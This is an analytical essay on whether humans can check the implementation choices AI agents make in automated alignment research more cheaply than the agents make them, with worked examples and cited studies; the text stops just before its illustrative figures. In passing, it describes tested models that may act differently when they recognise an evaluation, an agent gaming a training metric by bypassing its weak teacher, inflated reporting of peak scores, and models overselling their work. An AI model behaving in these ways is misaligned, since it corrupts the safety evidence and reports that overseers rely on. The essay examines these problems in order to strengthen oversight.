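# Whether checking an implementation choice is cheaper than making it

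## What an implementation choice is and why the cost of checking it matters

An implementation choice is a decision that a research plan leaves open, made while turning the plan into code, data handling or a procedure. Every experiment contains many of them, from how to split the data to what to call a file. At companies that develop AI, AI systems now make a large share of these choices, while people still decide what to study. This arrangement rests on the assumption that a person can check a choice with less effort than it would take to make it.

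Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. An AI agent is writing an evaluation to test another AI model for scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agent saves its work in a file called `scheming_test.py`. If the tested model can see that name, perhaps by listing the files in its working folder, it learns what the test measures. If it then behaves well, the score alone can't show whether it has no hidden objective or recognized the test.

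Once someone points out the file name, almost anyone can see the problem, and fixing it takes a few seconds. But someone first has to look at the name and realize that the tested model might read it. Bowkis and colleagues think a human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, and they expect reviewers to have trouble spotting errors that don't look like human ones. They add that models can sometimes tell from subtle clues who wrote a text, so information about a test could also leak through channels that no human reviewer would check. The paper's wider argument is about whether anyone can rely on automated safety research, but the file name is a useful example even for readers who reject that argument.

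### Choices, bugs and specifications

Whether the file name counts as a bug depends on the specification, the written statement of what the code or experiment should do. A bug is a departure from the specification, such as running 20 test cases when it requires 200. A choice arises where the specification allows several options and the code has to use one. The name `scheming_test.py` is a bad choice if the specification for the scheming test doesn't cover file names, but a bug if the specification rules out anything that could reveal the test's purpose to the tested model.

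To find a bug, a reader compares the code with the specification, and can often write an automatic test that fails when the two disagree. The specification doesn't settle an implementation choice, so the reader has to come up with the alternatives. Writing fuller specifications would help up to a point, but each detail a person settles that way is a choice they have made themselves, which is the work they wanted to hand over.

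A short piece of research code can contain many implementation choices. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to look for better ways of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. One method the agents found, Overlap Density, scores each training example by how well its weak label fits the strong model's internal representation of the data, then trains on the better-scoring half. Someone has to make several choices that aren't specified in the instruction to find a better training method. These include which layer of the model to take the representation from, how many neighboring examples to compare, and how much weight to give each part of the score. They also include favoring examples of middling uncertainty, with the peak at half the possible maximum, and keeping half of the examples, when 40 percent would also have been sensible.

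Other implementation choices are not numerical. Bowkis and colleagues describe automated red teaming, in which agents search for situations that make a model misbehave. The agents have to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the environment, how to interpret the record of what the model did, and how to present the results.

An implementation choice is consequential if a reasonable alternative, meaning one that a competent researcher might pick, would change the study's conclusion. The file name is consequential if the tested model behaves well under this name but would have schemed under a neutral one. Whether a choice is consequential therefore depends on the result of a second experiment, which in most cases nobody has run. A choice can also be a silent decision, which is one that appears in the code but not in the write-up, as is nearly always the case with file names.

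Code review is the usual place to catch both bad choices and bugs in software development. Someone other than the author reads a proposed change before the project accepts it. The author submits the change for review as a pull request. The reviewer can see the option the author chose, but sees the options the author passed over only if the author wrote them down.

The generator-verifier gap is the difference in effort between producing a piece of work and checking it. A sudoku, for example, may take half an hour to solve and a minute to check. Plans that leave implementation to AI systems need experiments to be easier to check than to produce, too. But a sudoku's rules fully specify what counts as a correct solution, so checking one takes no judgment. Research plans are rarely specified that completely, so checking whether an experiment implements one correctly usually does take judgment.

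### People set the question, agents build the experiment

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, splits the delegation of AI research into executing work, reviewing it, and making decisions. AI companies have delegated execution the most. As of November 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Companies have delegated decision-making the least, and people still set the higher-level directions and decide whether to take steps such as deploying a model.

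OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much the same arrangement at another company. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. To see what its agents work on, OpenAI sorted their output into six phases of AI research: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output. Implementation choices come up mostly in the build, run and analyze phases, after a person has said what the experiment is for.

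The project by Wen and colleagues, done partly through an Anthropic research program, shows who decided what in a single case. People chose the problem, the datasets, and the two models, a small one as teacher and a model about eight times its size as student. They also chose the measure of success, the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of the same student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

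The measure is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Nine agents each got their own deliberately vague starting direction. They then proposed methods, wrote the code, trained the models, analyzed the results and posted their findings to a shared forum. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods.

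In preliminary experiments, Wen and colleagues also tried prescribing the agents' workflow and found that this often made the results worse. Leaving the details open therefore helped make the agents productive, which gives teams a reason to do it. In August 2026, Anthropic went on to a larger project. People specified ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and sycophancy, and the benchmarks that measure them. Claude searched the literature, chose methods and data, trained the models and tested them. In one run on deception, it submitted more than 150 attempts, each with its own set of implementation choices. Another AI agent, acting as a monitor, read every method before it ran.

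*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, describes working with an agent that does not wait for a person between experiments, the highest level of autonomy it covers. The researcher looks at the agent's report from time to time, adjusts the priorities and refines the plan. A researcher who reads only the report will not see decisions the agent left out of it.

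Delegation is attractive because human time is scarce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that writing code and running an experiment now takes almost no human time, although the computing still costs money, and warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. If checking a choice took a researcher as long as making it, delegation would save little besides the typing, and nobody could get through 150 attempts. If the check were quick but often missed what mattered, the work would move fast, but the people who set the question could receive the answer to a different one. For example, they might ask whether the model schemes and find out only whether it schemes when it can read the name of the test. They would then have less control over the direction of the research than they seem to, even though no agent ever chose a research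 question.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project by Wen and colleagues, draws a similar conclusion. If agents can try ideas easily, the hard part of alignment research could become designing experiments whose results people can trust. Anthropic asks for humans to inspect methods as well as results. A good score does not show whether the method behind it addressed the problem. On a set of math problems, for example, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry.

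A person could also trust the agent in general instead of checking its individual choices. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. People rely on the second kind with colleagues all the time, since they often have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do the research well. Carlsmith thinks such evidence may be harder to get about an AI, even one that is not scheming, which makes inspecting the work more important. Sabotage would raise further problems, but honest mistakes are enough to make checking necessary. The agent that picked the name `scheming_test.py`, for example, was hiding nothing, and the name was if anything too revealing.

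### Judging a choice and finding one

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, criticizes people in the field for often citing a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what the human verifies, what information they see, or how anyone tracks their accuracy. "Checking" is similarly vague. It can mean judging a choice that somebody has pointed out or finding one that nobody has mentioned.

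Judging an implementation choice is different from finding it, and one development team's records of its own work illustrate the difference. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, analyzes 769 task records from 56 participants. For decisions about methods and parameters, the most common pattern, at 55.4%, was that an AI proposed an option and a person selected it. People made the final choice in 85.5% of these decisions. The recorded decisions may well have been closely supervised, but participants could only report decisions they knew about. Over four weeks, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5, and according to the report, each decision now rests on more agent work than one person can inspect closely. People can judge the options an agent proposes, but they would first have to find any choice it made between prompts without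 proposing it.

A reviewer who is asked about the file name can tell at once whether it is sensible for a file that the tested model can see. Other choices are harder to judge. For some, such as the 50 percent cutoff in Overlap Density, a reviewer might want to see the experiment rerun with another value, but would still know which choice to examine.

Suppose the same reviewer gets a pull request with forty files and no specific question. The name is visible at the top of one file, but to catch it, the reviewer has to treat file names as part of the experiment, when in most code they are only labels. The same is true of log messages, default settings and the order of examples, and it is not obvious where the list would end.

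Whoever creates the file has to name it, even if they give the name no thought, whereas a reader can overlook the name. This is one reason to suspect that finding a choice could be harder than making it. However, a reader comes to the code fresh and may question what the maker took for granted, which is a large part of why projects have reviewers.

Mistakes in judging a choice also leave different traces from mistakes in noticing one. A reviewer who considers a choice, such as a name, and wrongly accepts it can leave a comment that a colleague can later dispute. A reviewer who never noticed the choice has nothing to write, and their approval looks just like that of a reviewer who considered it and was satisfied. Whether checking takes less effort than making may therefore depend on whether someone has already pointed out the choice. Once someone has, a person might judge it with a small fraction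 of the effort it took to make, but finding a choice nobody has pointed out might take as much effort as working through the implementation again.

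## The dispute over whether experiment code is easy to check

Plans for automating research often rely on the principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave this as one of five reasons for optimism in a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. If the principle holds for alignment research, people can leave most of the production to AI systems and focus on evaluation. Supporters and critics have since argued about whether it holds, and some of their arguments concern judging a choice while others concern finding one.

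### The general principle

Leike gives examples from many areas. Soccer fans can tell which team is winning without being able to play well. Shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and companies assess their employees in a small fraction of the time the employees spend working.

The example closest to research is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of it take about 12 hours in total. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they made the same accept-or-reject decision 77% of the time. Leike takes this as a sign that reviewers learn a lot about a paper with roughly a hundredth of the effort of writing it.

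Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 62.5% of them. The figure also measures agreement about a paper's overall merit, so two committees can agree even if both overlook the same badly chosen setting. It is some evidence that people can judge a finished paper with little effort, but little evidence about whether they find the choices inside it.

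Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a human researcher who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again from scratch. This is a good argument about judging research, because a researcher who wants to convince colleagues will show them where to look. It is weaker when an agent has made a choice without noticing, because the agent can't point that choice out.

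The formal support for the principle comes from computer science. NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square, rather than exponentially. One NP problem asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Adding up the right numbers takes a moment, but finding them can take far longer, since a list of 50 numbers has 2<sup>50</sup> possible selections, or about a quadrillion. Leike notes that most computer scientists believe NP contains many problems whose solutions are quick to check but not quick to find.

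Skeptics object that this comparison assumes its conclusion. A problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are quick to check. The belief about NP is therefore that checking is easier than solving for problems with easy checks, which doesn't establish that experiment code is such a problem. The everyday examples may be selected in a similar way. People tend to watch sports they can follow, and companies prefer to outsource work they can check. Leike's own discussion of consumer products includes nutritional supplements as a counterexample. Buyers can't measure what is in a supplement without expensive laboratory equipment, and many supplements don't contain what the label promises.

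Outside NP, making something can be easier than checking it. Anybody can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and exits. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

Supporters of the principle reply that the person who ordered the work doesn't have to accept every program. They can ask for one that obviously stops, and send back anything they can't follow. In the same way, a reviewer on a research team never has to settle the hardest cases, because they can ask for 2,000 test cases if they aren't sure that 200 are enough, or for a simpler data filter if they can't follow a complicated one.

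Sending work back works well for choices that look doubtful. But reviewers only send back what they have noticed, and the file name `scheming_test.py` doesn't look like a borderline case. Sending work back therefore makes choices easier to judge, but the ones that need judging are about as hard to find as before.

Skeptics also point out that some checks have to hold for every possible input, which they consider a much bigger difficulty than borderline cases. In the list-of-numbers example, five numbers with the right total prove that the answer is "yes", but proving that the answer is "no" requires ruling out every selection, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for all lists. Similarly, one example is enough to show that a pull request contains a bad choice, but to show that it contains none, the reviewer has to consider every choice and the reasonable alternatives to each.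 Approving a pull request roughly amounts to claiming that it contains no bad choices.

Leike (2023) made much the same distinction in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Speaking about a model that writes an entire code base, Leike said that so much buggy code exists because people aren't very good at finding all the bugs. If a second model identifies the faulty line and an input on which it fails, a person can confirm the bug much more easily than they could have found it. But Leike added that the second model may not find every problem, and that proving a bug exists sometimes takes a test so complicated that somebody has to check the test as well.

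The talk therefore supports the claim that flaws are easy to judge, but it leaves finding them to an assistant. Leike's essay reports that in an early OpenAI experiment with text summaries, model-written critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone.

A reviewer may not need to find every mistake. Authors don't write flawless papers either, and delegation can be worthwhile if review catches a fair share of the mistakes. How large a share is enough depends on how many mistakes there are and what happens to the ones the reviewer misses. Suppose an experiment contains three bad consequential choices and a reviewer has a 70% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance of catching all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. That might be fine for a prototype that others will soon test, but it probably isn't for a test that a company uses to decide whether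 to release a model.

Leike names several exceptions to the principle. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognizing that some scrambled data contains one. Another exception is code that a reviewer is afraid to run because it might be harmful. Leike suggests rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

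When the maker is honest, reviewers can run the code, which helps a great deal with bugs that crash the program or produce absurd numbers. It helps much less with implementation choices, because code that contains a bad choice usually still runs. The scheming test with the revealing file name would finish without an error and print a plausible score. The reviewer would have to run it again with a different name to learn anything about the choice, and they would first have to suspect the name.

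### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues adopt Leike's 2024 proposal to sort research tasks along a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer, while a fuzzy task lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree. They class proving a mathematical result and writing code for an experiment as crisp, and identifying objects in images and working out what a research paper implies as fuzzy.

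A fuzzy task can be easy to check. People recognize a bus in a photograph at once, although they would struggle to define exactly what makes it a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, which they call hard to supervise. Judging the name `scheming_test.py` is a little like recognizing the bus, because it is easy even without a rule for which names are revealing.

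It is questionable to group experiment code with mathematical proof as easy to check. Leike's own example of a crisp coding task was the programming competition, where software runs each entry against the organizers' tests. Researchers can write tests for parts of an experiment, such as whether the program loads the right model or runs all 200 cases. But they can't write one for the final result, because they are running the experiment to find out what that result is.

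Bowkis and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the crisp-looking tasks given to agents "contain many judgement calls about details", and that these calls affect larger, fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment is valid and how far the findings of several experiments depend on the same assumptions. That dependence matters when a company combines the findings into an overall assessment of a model's safety. Their position is consistent if writing the code counts as crisp only after someone has settled the details, but in practice the agent settles them while it writes the code.

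Some critics of the classification go further and say that checking code against a specification is a fuzzy task. No specification covers everything its author wants, and some requirements only become apparent when a programmer looks at the data. Suppose a plan says to train a classifier to spot deceptive answers and to report its accuracy. When the agent loads the data, 95% of the answers turn out to be honest. A classifier that labels every answer honest is then 95% accurate but spots no deception. The code meets the specification, but the researcher would have wanted another measure, such as the average of the accuracy on honest answers and the accuracy on deceptive ones, which would give this classifier 50%.

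A careful programmer would have asked whether to use accuracy when 95% of the answers are honest. A reviewer who checks the code against the specification line by line sees that the specification calls for accuracy and the code computes it, and has no reason to object. If someone mentions the 95% figure, the reviewer needs about a minute to see that labelling every answer honest would give 95% accuracy. The critics' argument is therefore mostly that such problems are hard to notice.

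Formal specifications are the main exception. A mathematician can state a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and software will verify any proof of it, however long. A person still has to make sure the formal statement matches what they meant, but they don't have to read the proof. Most experiments in AI safety have nothing comparable, because nobody knows how to write "this test measures whether the model schemes" as a formula.

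Documentation written by the agent only partly solves the problem of checking its code. A reviewer can compare the documentation with the plan more quickly than they can read the code. But somebody still has to check that the documentation is accurate, and an agent that overlooked a choice while coding will probably leave it out of the documentation too.

It seems fairest to call experiment code crisp where the specification determines what the code should do, and fuzzy where it doesn't. Implementation choices are by definition the ones the specification leaves open, so they all fall in the fuzzy part. Even if most lines of an experiment are easy to verify, a reviewer can infer little from that about how hard its choices are to check.

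### Judgment calls that run through the whole workflow

Experiment code might still be easy to check if its judgment calls came in a few known places. Leike makes roughly this optimistic case in the 2026 post *Alignment is not solved*. Leike writes that Claude was by then producing almost all of the team's research code. The team had spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of hard, fuzzy tasks and had made little progress. Leike doubts that this has to hold up automated research, because many areas of alignment have metrics that agents can work to improve, such as the "performance gap recovered" from the project by Wen and colleagues. Leike adds that decisions requiring research taste take up only a small fraction of the team's time. And since the agents would be doing research at about a human level, Leike expects human experts to be able to understand it.

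One reply to the post is that fuzzy judgment is spread throughout the work, so nobody can separate it out and audit it. An agent that writes a new code base makes dozens of judgment calls, about how to structure the code so that people can read it, what to plot, and which patterns in the data to mention. Every long task that looks crisp contains calls like these. Checking the fuzzy parts requires knowing where they are, and if they are everywhere, there are too many to check them all.

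This argument is about finding the choices that need checking. It is also why the little time researchers spend on taste is not very reassuring. Leike counts decisions that someone stops to think about, which leaves out choices that take too little time for anyone to record, such as naming a file or accepting a default setting.

Leike accepts that there are many such choices but thinks most of them arguably don't matter much. That seems right, since the choice between two readable ways of arranging the same code won't change a study's conclusion, and neither will most file names. If reviewers knew which choices mattered, they could check those and ignore the rest.

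Reviewers don't know in advance which judgment calls matter. Suppose an experiment contains 60 judgment calls, two of them consequential, and a reviewer needs five minutes to check each one. The reviewer could check those two in ten minutes if they were known, but would need five hours to check all 60. Leike's answer and the objection to it are compatible, since most calls can be harmless even if nobody can quickly tell which ones are. Whether the answer helps in practice depends on how well a reviewer can guess a choice's effect before examining it closely.

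Leike also suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication is good at catching accidents, such as a lucky random seed (the number that sets the random elements of a run), but worse at catching a mistake that every copy of a model tends to make. In human science, different groups have different habits, which makes one group's odd choice easier to notice. Bowkis and colleagues expect less variety among AI agents, because they share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and training methods. For example, if ten copies of the same agent each build the scheming test and all give the file a revealing name, the result will replicate despite the flaw.

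Leike thinks that people will keep evaluating the important results during this period, and that once they recognize a shared error, they can prompt the agents to avoid it. This would take little effort, since one new instruction could prevent the same mistake in every later experiment. But again, someone has to recognize the error first.

### The record of empirical science

Carlsmith gives a different reason for optimism: people have long been fairly good at evaluating empirical research. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a clear quantitative measure improved. In normal science, such as biology or physics, they ask whether an experiment was well conducted, how to interpret it, whether the interpretation fits other data, and what to try next. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they mostly think and argue,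 without ever seeing the answer.

Normal science is fuzzier than number-go-up work, but Carlsmith thinks its record is strong. Researchers have made a lot of clear progress, and recognized experts often agree about it. This is because experiments can prove an idea wrong and researchers can use formal methods such as mathematics. Evaluation is weaker where these are lacking. For example, neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

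Carlsmith sees much of alignment research as normal science. Researchers who disagree about what a result means can derive predictions from each interpretation and test them. They could also test an implementation choice by rerunning the experiment with the alternative. Carlsmith notes that some alignment experiments could become expensive, particularly if they require training models from scratch, and so could these reruns.

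The history of science is good evidence that research communities eventually correct many mistakes, but weaker evidence that a single reader finds them when the work first appears. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has generally progressed, but credit repeated testing more than the judgment of individual scientists. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists widely believed light traveled through, despite a lack of evidence. Michelson and Morley's experiment cast doubt on it in 1887, and Einstein's theory of special relativity followed in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues add that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test with confidence.

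The two accounts are closer than they first appear, because both give much of the credit to feedback from experiments. Carlsmith's argument covers both finding mistakes and judging them, since later experiments can expose a mistake that no reader noticed. But relying on later experiments makes the full burden of checking hard to state, because it includes the reviewer's hour of reading, other people's later work, and whatever goes wrong before they finish.

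### Checking results instead of reading code

Reviewers might not need to read the code at all if later results expose bad choices. Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is a prominent supporter of this approach in software development. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code by hand’* that Cherny has stopped writing code manually. Cherny has also described the automation of programming as a series of steps. At the third step, a team that gets bad output asks what information the model was missing and how to supply it next time, rather than whether anybody read the code. Cherny places Anthropic at this step and says he has moved on to the fourth himself.

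Cherny attaches conditions to this. The model needs ways to test its own work from beginning to end. Automated review and sandboxing (running code in a closed-off environment where it can do little damage) stay in place at every step. Teams should also confirm that their process for catching mistakes works before they automate more.

A standing instruction to use neutral names for anything the tested model can see saves work because it fixes the problem in all of a team's later experiments, whereas a reviewer who catches `scheming_test.py` by reading fixes only one. If the team runs hundreds of experiments, the effort per experiment is close to zero.

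An anecdote from WorkOS, a software company, shows the approach at its best. Cherny had banned classes, which bundle data with the functions that use it, from Claude Code's codebase. Engineers slipped some in on weekends, and he removed them on Mondays. When the model began to write classes too, business results were as good or better, and Cherny concluded that the rule had been a matter of opinion.

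Everybody involved knew about the choice between classes and functions, so the example is about how to judge a known choice. Cherny judged it by its results, which contradicted an expert's firm opinion, and that counts against relying on expert readers. The product also had users, who would complain or leave if it got worse. An experiment usually has no such independent signal. Its outcome is the measurement, which a bad implementation choice can change without causing any visible failure.

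A person checking the outcome may also see only the agent's own account of it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that often oversell their work and downplay its problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. An honest agent's account can be similarly misleading if it leaves out decisions the agent made.

Other kinds of research do get independent signals. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die if it doesn't. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a person. According to the note, work that makes AI more capable or profitable should get fairly direct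 feedback at tolerable risk, because researchers can eventually see whether an idea that is hard to judge on paper improves benchmark scores.

Alignment research may have no equivalent, according to the note. Nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence to see whether the safety research was right and then correct the mistake. Researchers have to rely on indirect measures, which a bad implementation choice may distort. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about iteration in general. In most fields, later research or real use reveals undetected errors, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned model before anyone discovers the error.

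This limits the approach most severely for the most important tests. Plenty of alignment work has lower stakes and quicker feedback. For example, if a training method looks good only because of a quirk in one team's code, other teams will probably notice when they try it on a new model and it doesn't help.

### Which results get a second look

Even where feedback is safe, it exposes a bad choice only if someone investigates the result. Researchers tend to search the code for mistakes when a score is disappointing, and to look less hard when it is as high as they hoped.

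The measure used by Wen and colleagues, performance gap recovered, can illustrate the effect. Suppose a weak teacher model scores 60 on a test and the student would score 80 if it trained on correct labels. If the student scores 65 after training with a new method, the performance gap recovered is (65 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 0.25.

Suppose the agent makes one of two bad choices. It might set the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step, too low, so that the student reaches only 61 and the measure drops to 0.05. Or it might track the student's test score throughout training and report the highest value, 69, instead of the final one. The measure then rises to 0.45, although the method is no better than before. Researchers who expected a good result will probably investigate the 0.05 and find that the learning rate was too low, but the 0.45 looks like a success,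 so they may build on it.

If errors that make a method look bad are at first as common as errors that make it look good, this habit removes more of the first kind. Most of the remaining errors then make the method look good. Repeating the process doesn't correct the imbalance, and may make it worse if agents keep adjusting their methods in whatever way raises the score.

The habit can also hide errors that make a method look bad. When researchers expect a method to do poorly and it gets 0.05, they may drop it without checking the learning rate. Whether they check a choice therefore depends partly on the result they hoped for or expected, and only partly on how likely the choice is to be wrong.

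Researchers can resist this. Wen and colleagues did when they disqualified the agent that had bypassed its weak teacher on the math problems, even though its method scored well. A team could also decide in advance to examine its best results as closely as its worst. But a surprising result is only a sign that something may be wrong. Someone still has to search the code for the choice that caused it, and that search is part of the work of checking by results.

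`scheming_test.py` might not even produce a surprising result. The researchers were hoping for a reassuring score, so getting one would give them no reason to open the file.

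## The steps of checking a choice and what each one costs

To check an implementation choice, a person has to read enough of the code to follow it, notice that there was a choice, think of reasonable alternatives, estimate how each would affect the result, and judge whether the choice was good. Whoever made the choice did some of this too, but usually knew more at the time. Whether checking takes less effort than making the choice therefore depends on how much of that knowledge the checker has to rebuild.

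In a made-up experiment, a team wants to know whether a new training method makes a model give fewer deceptive answers. An AI agent trains the model, asks it the same 1,000 questions before and after training, and has a second model, the judge, score each answer for deceptiveness. The team's plan doesn't go into more detail, so the agent has to write the judge's prompt, set the score above which an answer counts as deceptive, decide which answers to exclude, and pick which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) to test. Including smaller decisions, it makes 40 choices, three of which are consequential.

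### Reading the code

The agent that built the experiment had the team's request, the data, and the output of every failed version, but a reviewer starts with the finished code and whatever the agent wrote about it. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), a study of the order in which people review files, cites earlier research that found reviewers most needed to know the reasons for a change. In *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025), one developer describes starting a review by asking, "do I know what he wants to do here?"

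*Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed ten experts carrying out 25 reviews. In most reviews, the reviewer first looked for context in the description of the change, the issue behind it and other sources. In a fifth of the sessions, the reviewer also had to look at other pull requests. Reviewers who had helped plan a change needed to search much less. One explained that after agreeing on a solution with the author, they mostly had to check whether the code matched what they expected.

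*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it. The reviewer has to reconstruct the author's logic before judging it, whereas the author comes to understand it while writing. The article is a perspective piece without measurements, and its comparison leaves out work that only the writer does, such as looking up functions and fixing crashes.

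Still, some developers report a similar difficulty. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use AI agents at work. One said they could review their own code much faster than anyone else's, and compared reviewing code to reading handwriting. Another wanted to make a very small change to an agent's code, something like a font size, but first spent quite a bit of time understanding the code.

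Each new reader also has to do this work again. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, but everyone who checks it has to reconstruct it. If three people review the deception experiment, the team does the reading three times.

### Noticing a choice

A reader can follow every line of a program without seeing which lines could reasonably have been different. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines an implicit assumption in AI-written code as one that the prompt doesn't state, that the code behaves as if it were true, and that has at least one alternative that would also satisfy the prompt but make the code behave differently on some input. By this definition, a reader needs at least a vague alternative in mind to recognize a choice, so noticing a choice already includes part of the next step.

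In one of Wu's examples, a model is asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. Its seven-line answer contains four assumptions. The code returns the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, stops at the first pair that works, returns an empty list if none does, and uses extra memory to save time. The benchmark contains 676 assumptions across 180 programming tasks, or 3.8 per task. An experiment usually takes far more than seven lines of code, so 40 choices may be a low estimate.

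Even a tool that looks only for design decisions misses some of them. Wu tested how well open-source models could identify the design decisions annotated in the benchmark. The best setup scored 0.66 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall.

Some choices don't appear in the code. For example, if the agent in the deception experiment doesn't remove duplicate questions, no line shows that. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight AI-written data analyses. The participants flagged explicit mistakes more often than omissions. In a task about predicting sales, none of them named the variables the AI should have added. They had no professional programming experience and saw a description instead of the code, so experts reading the code would probably do better. But experts would also have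 no line of code to check for an omission.

An omission may be easier to see in the data than in the code. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) gave 22 professionals at a software company an AI assistant's analyses to check, along with its code, its explanations and tables of the data at each stage. One task asked for the five top-rated Nivea products, and the AI missed those under the brand name "Nivea Men". Code that filters for "Nivea" looks reasonable on its own, but one analyst saw the other brand name in the tables. In a different task, an analyst worked out the steps the question required and then realized that the AI had skipped an average. Both analysts found the problem by redoing a little of the analysis.

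### Alternatives, effects and judgment

The maker may know the alternatives from having tried them. Suppose the agent tested a stricter prompt for the judge and dropped it because the judge then labeled jokes as lies. A reviewer who sees only the final prompt might suggest the stricter one and have to rediscover the problem with jokes.

Supplying a list of alternatives doesn't remove all of this work, because someone still has to weigh them. In a second survey, Virk and Liu showed 18 business professionals analyses broken into clear steps, half of them with two alternatives for each step. Participants detected more flaws with the alternatives on four of the eight tasks and fewer on three. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price within a range but tested only one price. Eight of nine people noticed this without the alternatives, compared with four of nine who had them. Groups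 of nine are too small for a firm conclusion, but the alternatives may have distracted people from a simple mistake.

Making a choice can also be easier than checking it because a maker can stay within the options they understand, while a checker has to deal with whatever the maker chose. This point comes from the discussion of alignment researcher John Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. A researcher who doesn't understand an elaborate statistical correction can use a simple one in their own experiment. If an agent used the elaborate one, the researcher reviewing its work has to learn it, take it on trust or ask for something simpler. The essay itself focuses more on flaws that nobody thinks to ask about. Wentworth believes most household goods have defects that would be worth paying to avoid, but that buyers don't know what to look for.

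Once a reviewer has an alternative in mind, the effort needed to estimate its effect depends largely on what the agent saved. Suppose a model gave deceptive answers to 200 of 1,000 questions before training. After training, it refuses to answer 400 of the questions and gives deceptive answers to 120 of the other 600. The deception rate fell from 20% to 12% if refusals count as honest answers, but stayed at 20% if they are excluded. A reviewer can work this out in a moment if the agent saved the number of refusals, but not from the 12% alone.

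With the judge's scores on file, the reviewer can try a different threshold in seconds, but other alternatives require more than arithmetic. A new prompt for the judge means scoring 2,000 answers again, and a different checkpoint means generating new answers first. Testing another learning rate requires retraining the model, perhaps several times, because training runs can differ by chance. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), which covers automated research on data systems, describes how testing many combinations of settings can make one iteration take hours and a whole project take weeks.

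Outsiders may not be able to repeat the original run. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, 83% of the AI research systems it surveyed release their code, but only 38% release their random seeds and traces (records of what the agent did). A colleague with access to the team's files would usually have a better chance of repeating the run.

The checker is least likely to be at a disadvantage in the judgment step. Whether a refusal should count as an honest answer depends on what the team wanted to learn, and the person who asked the question may know that better than the agent. Given the two percentages, that person might decide in a minute.

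### Adding up the cost

The cost of a check is roughly:

reading + (number of choices × noticing) + (number flagged × (alternatives + rerun))

"Noticing" is the time it takes to consider whether something could reasonably have been different. "Alternatives" includes thinking of other options, estimating their effects and judging the choice. The figures below are illustrative.

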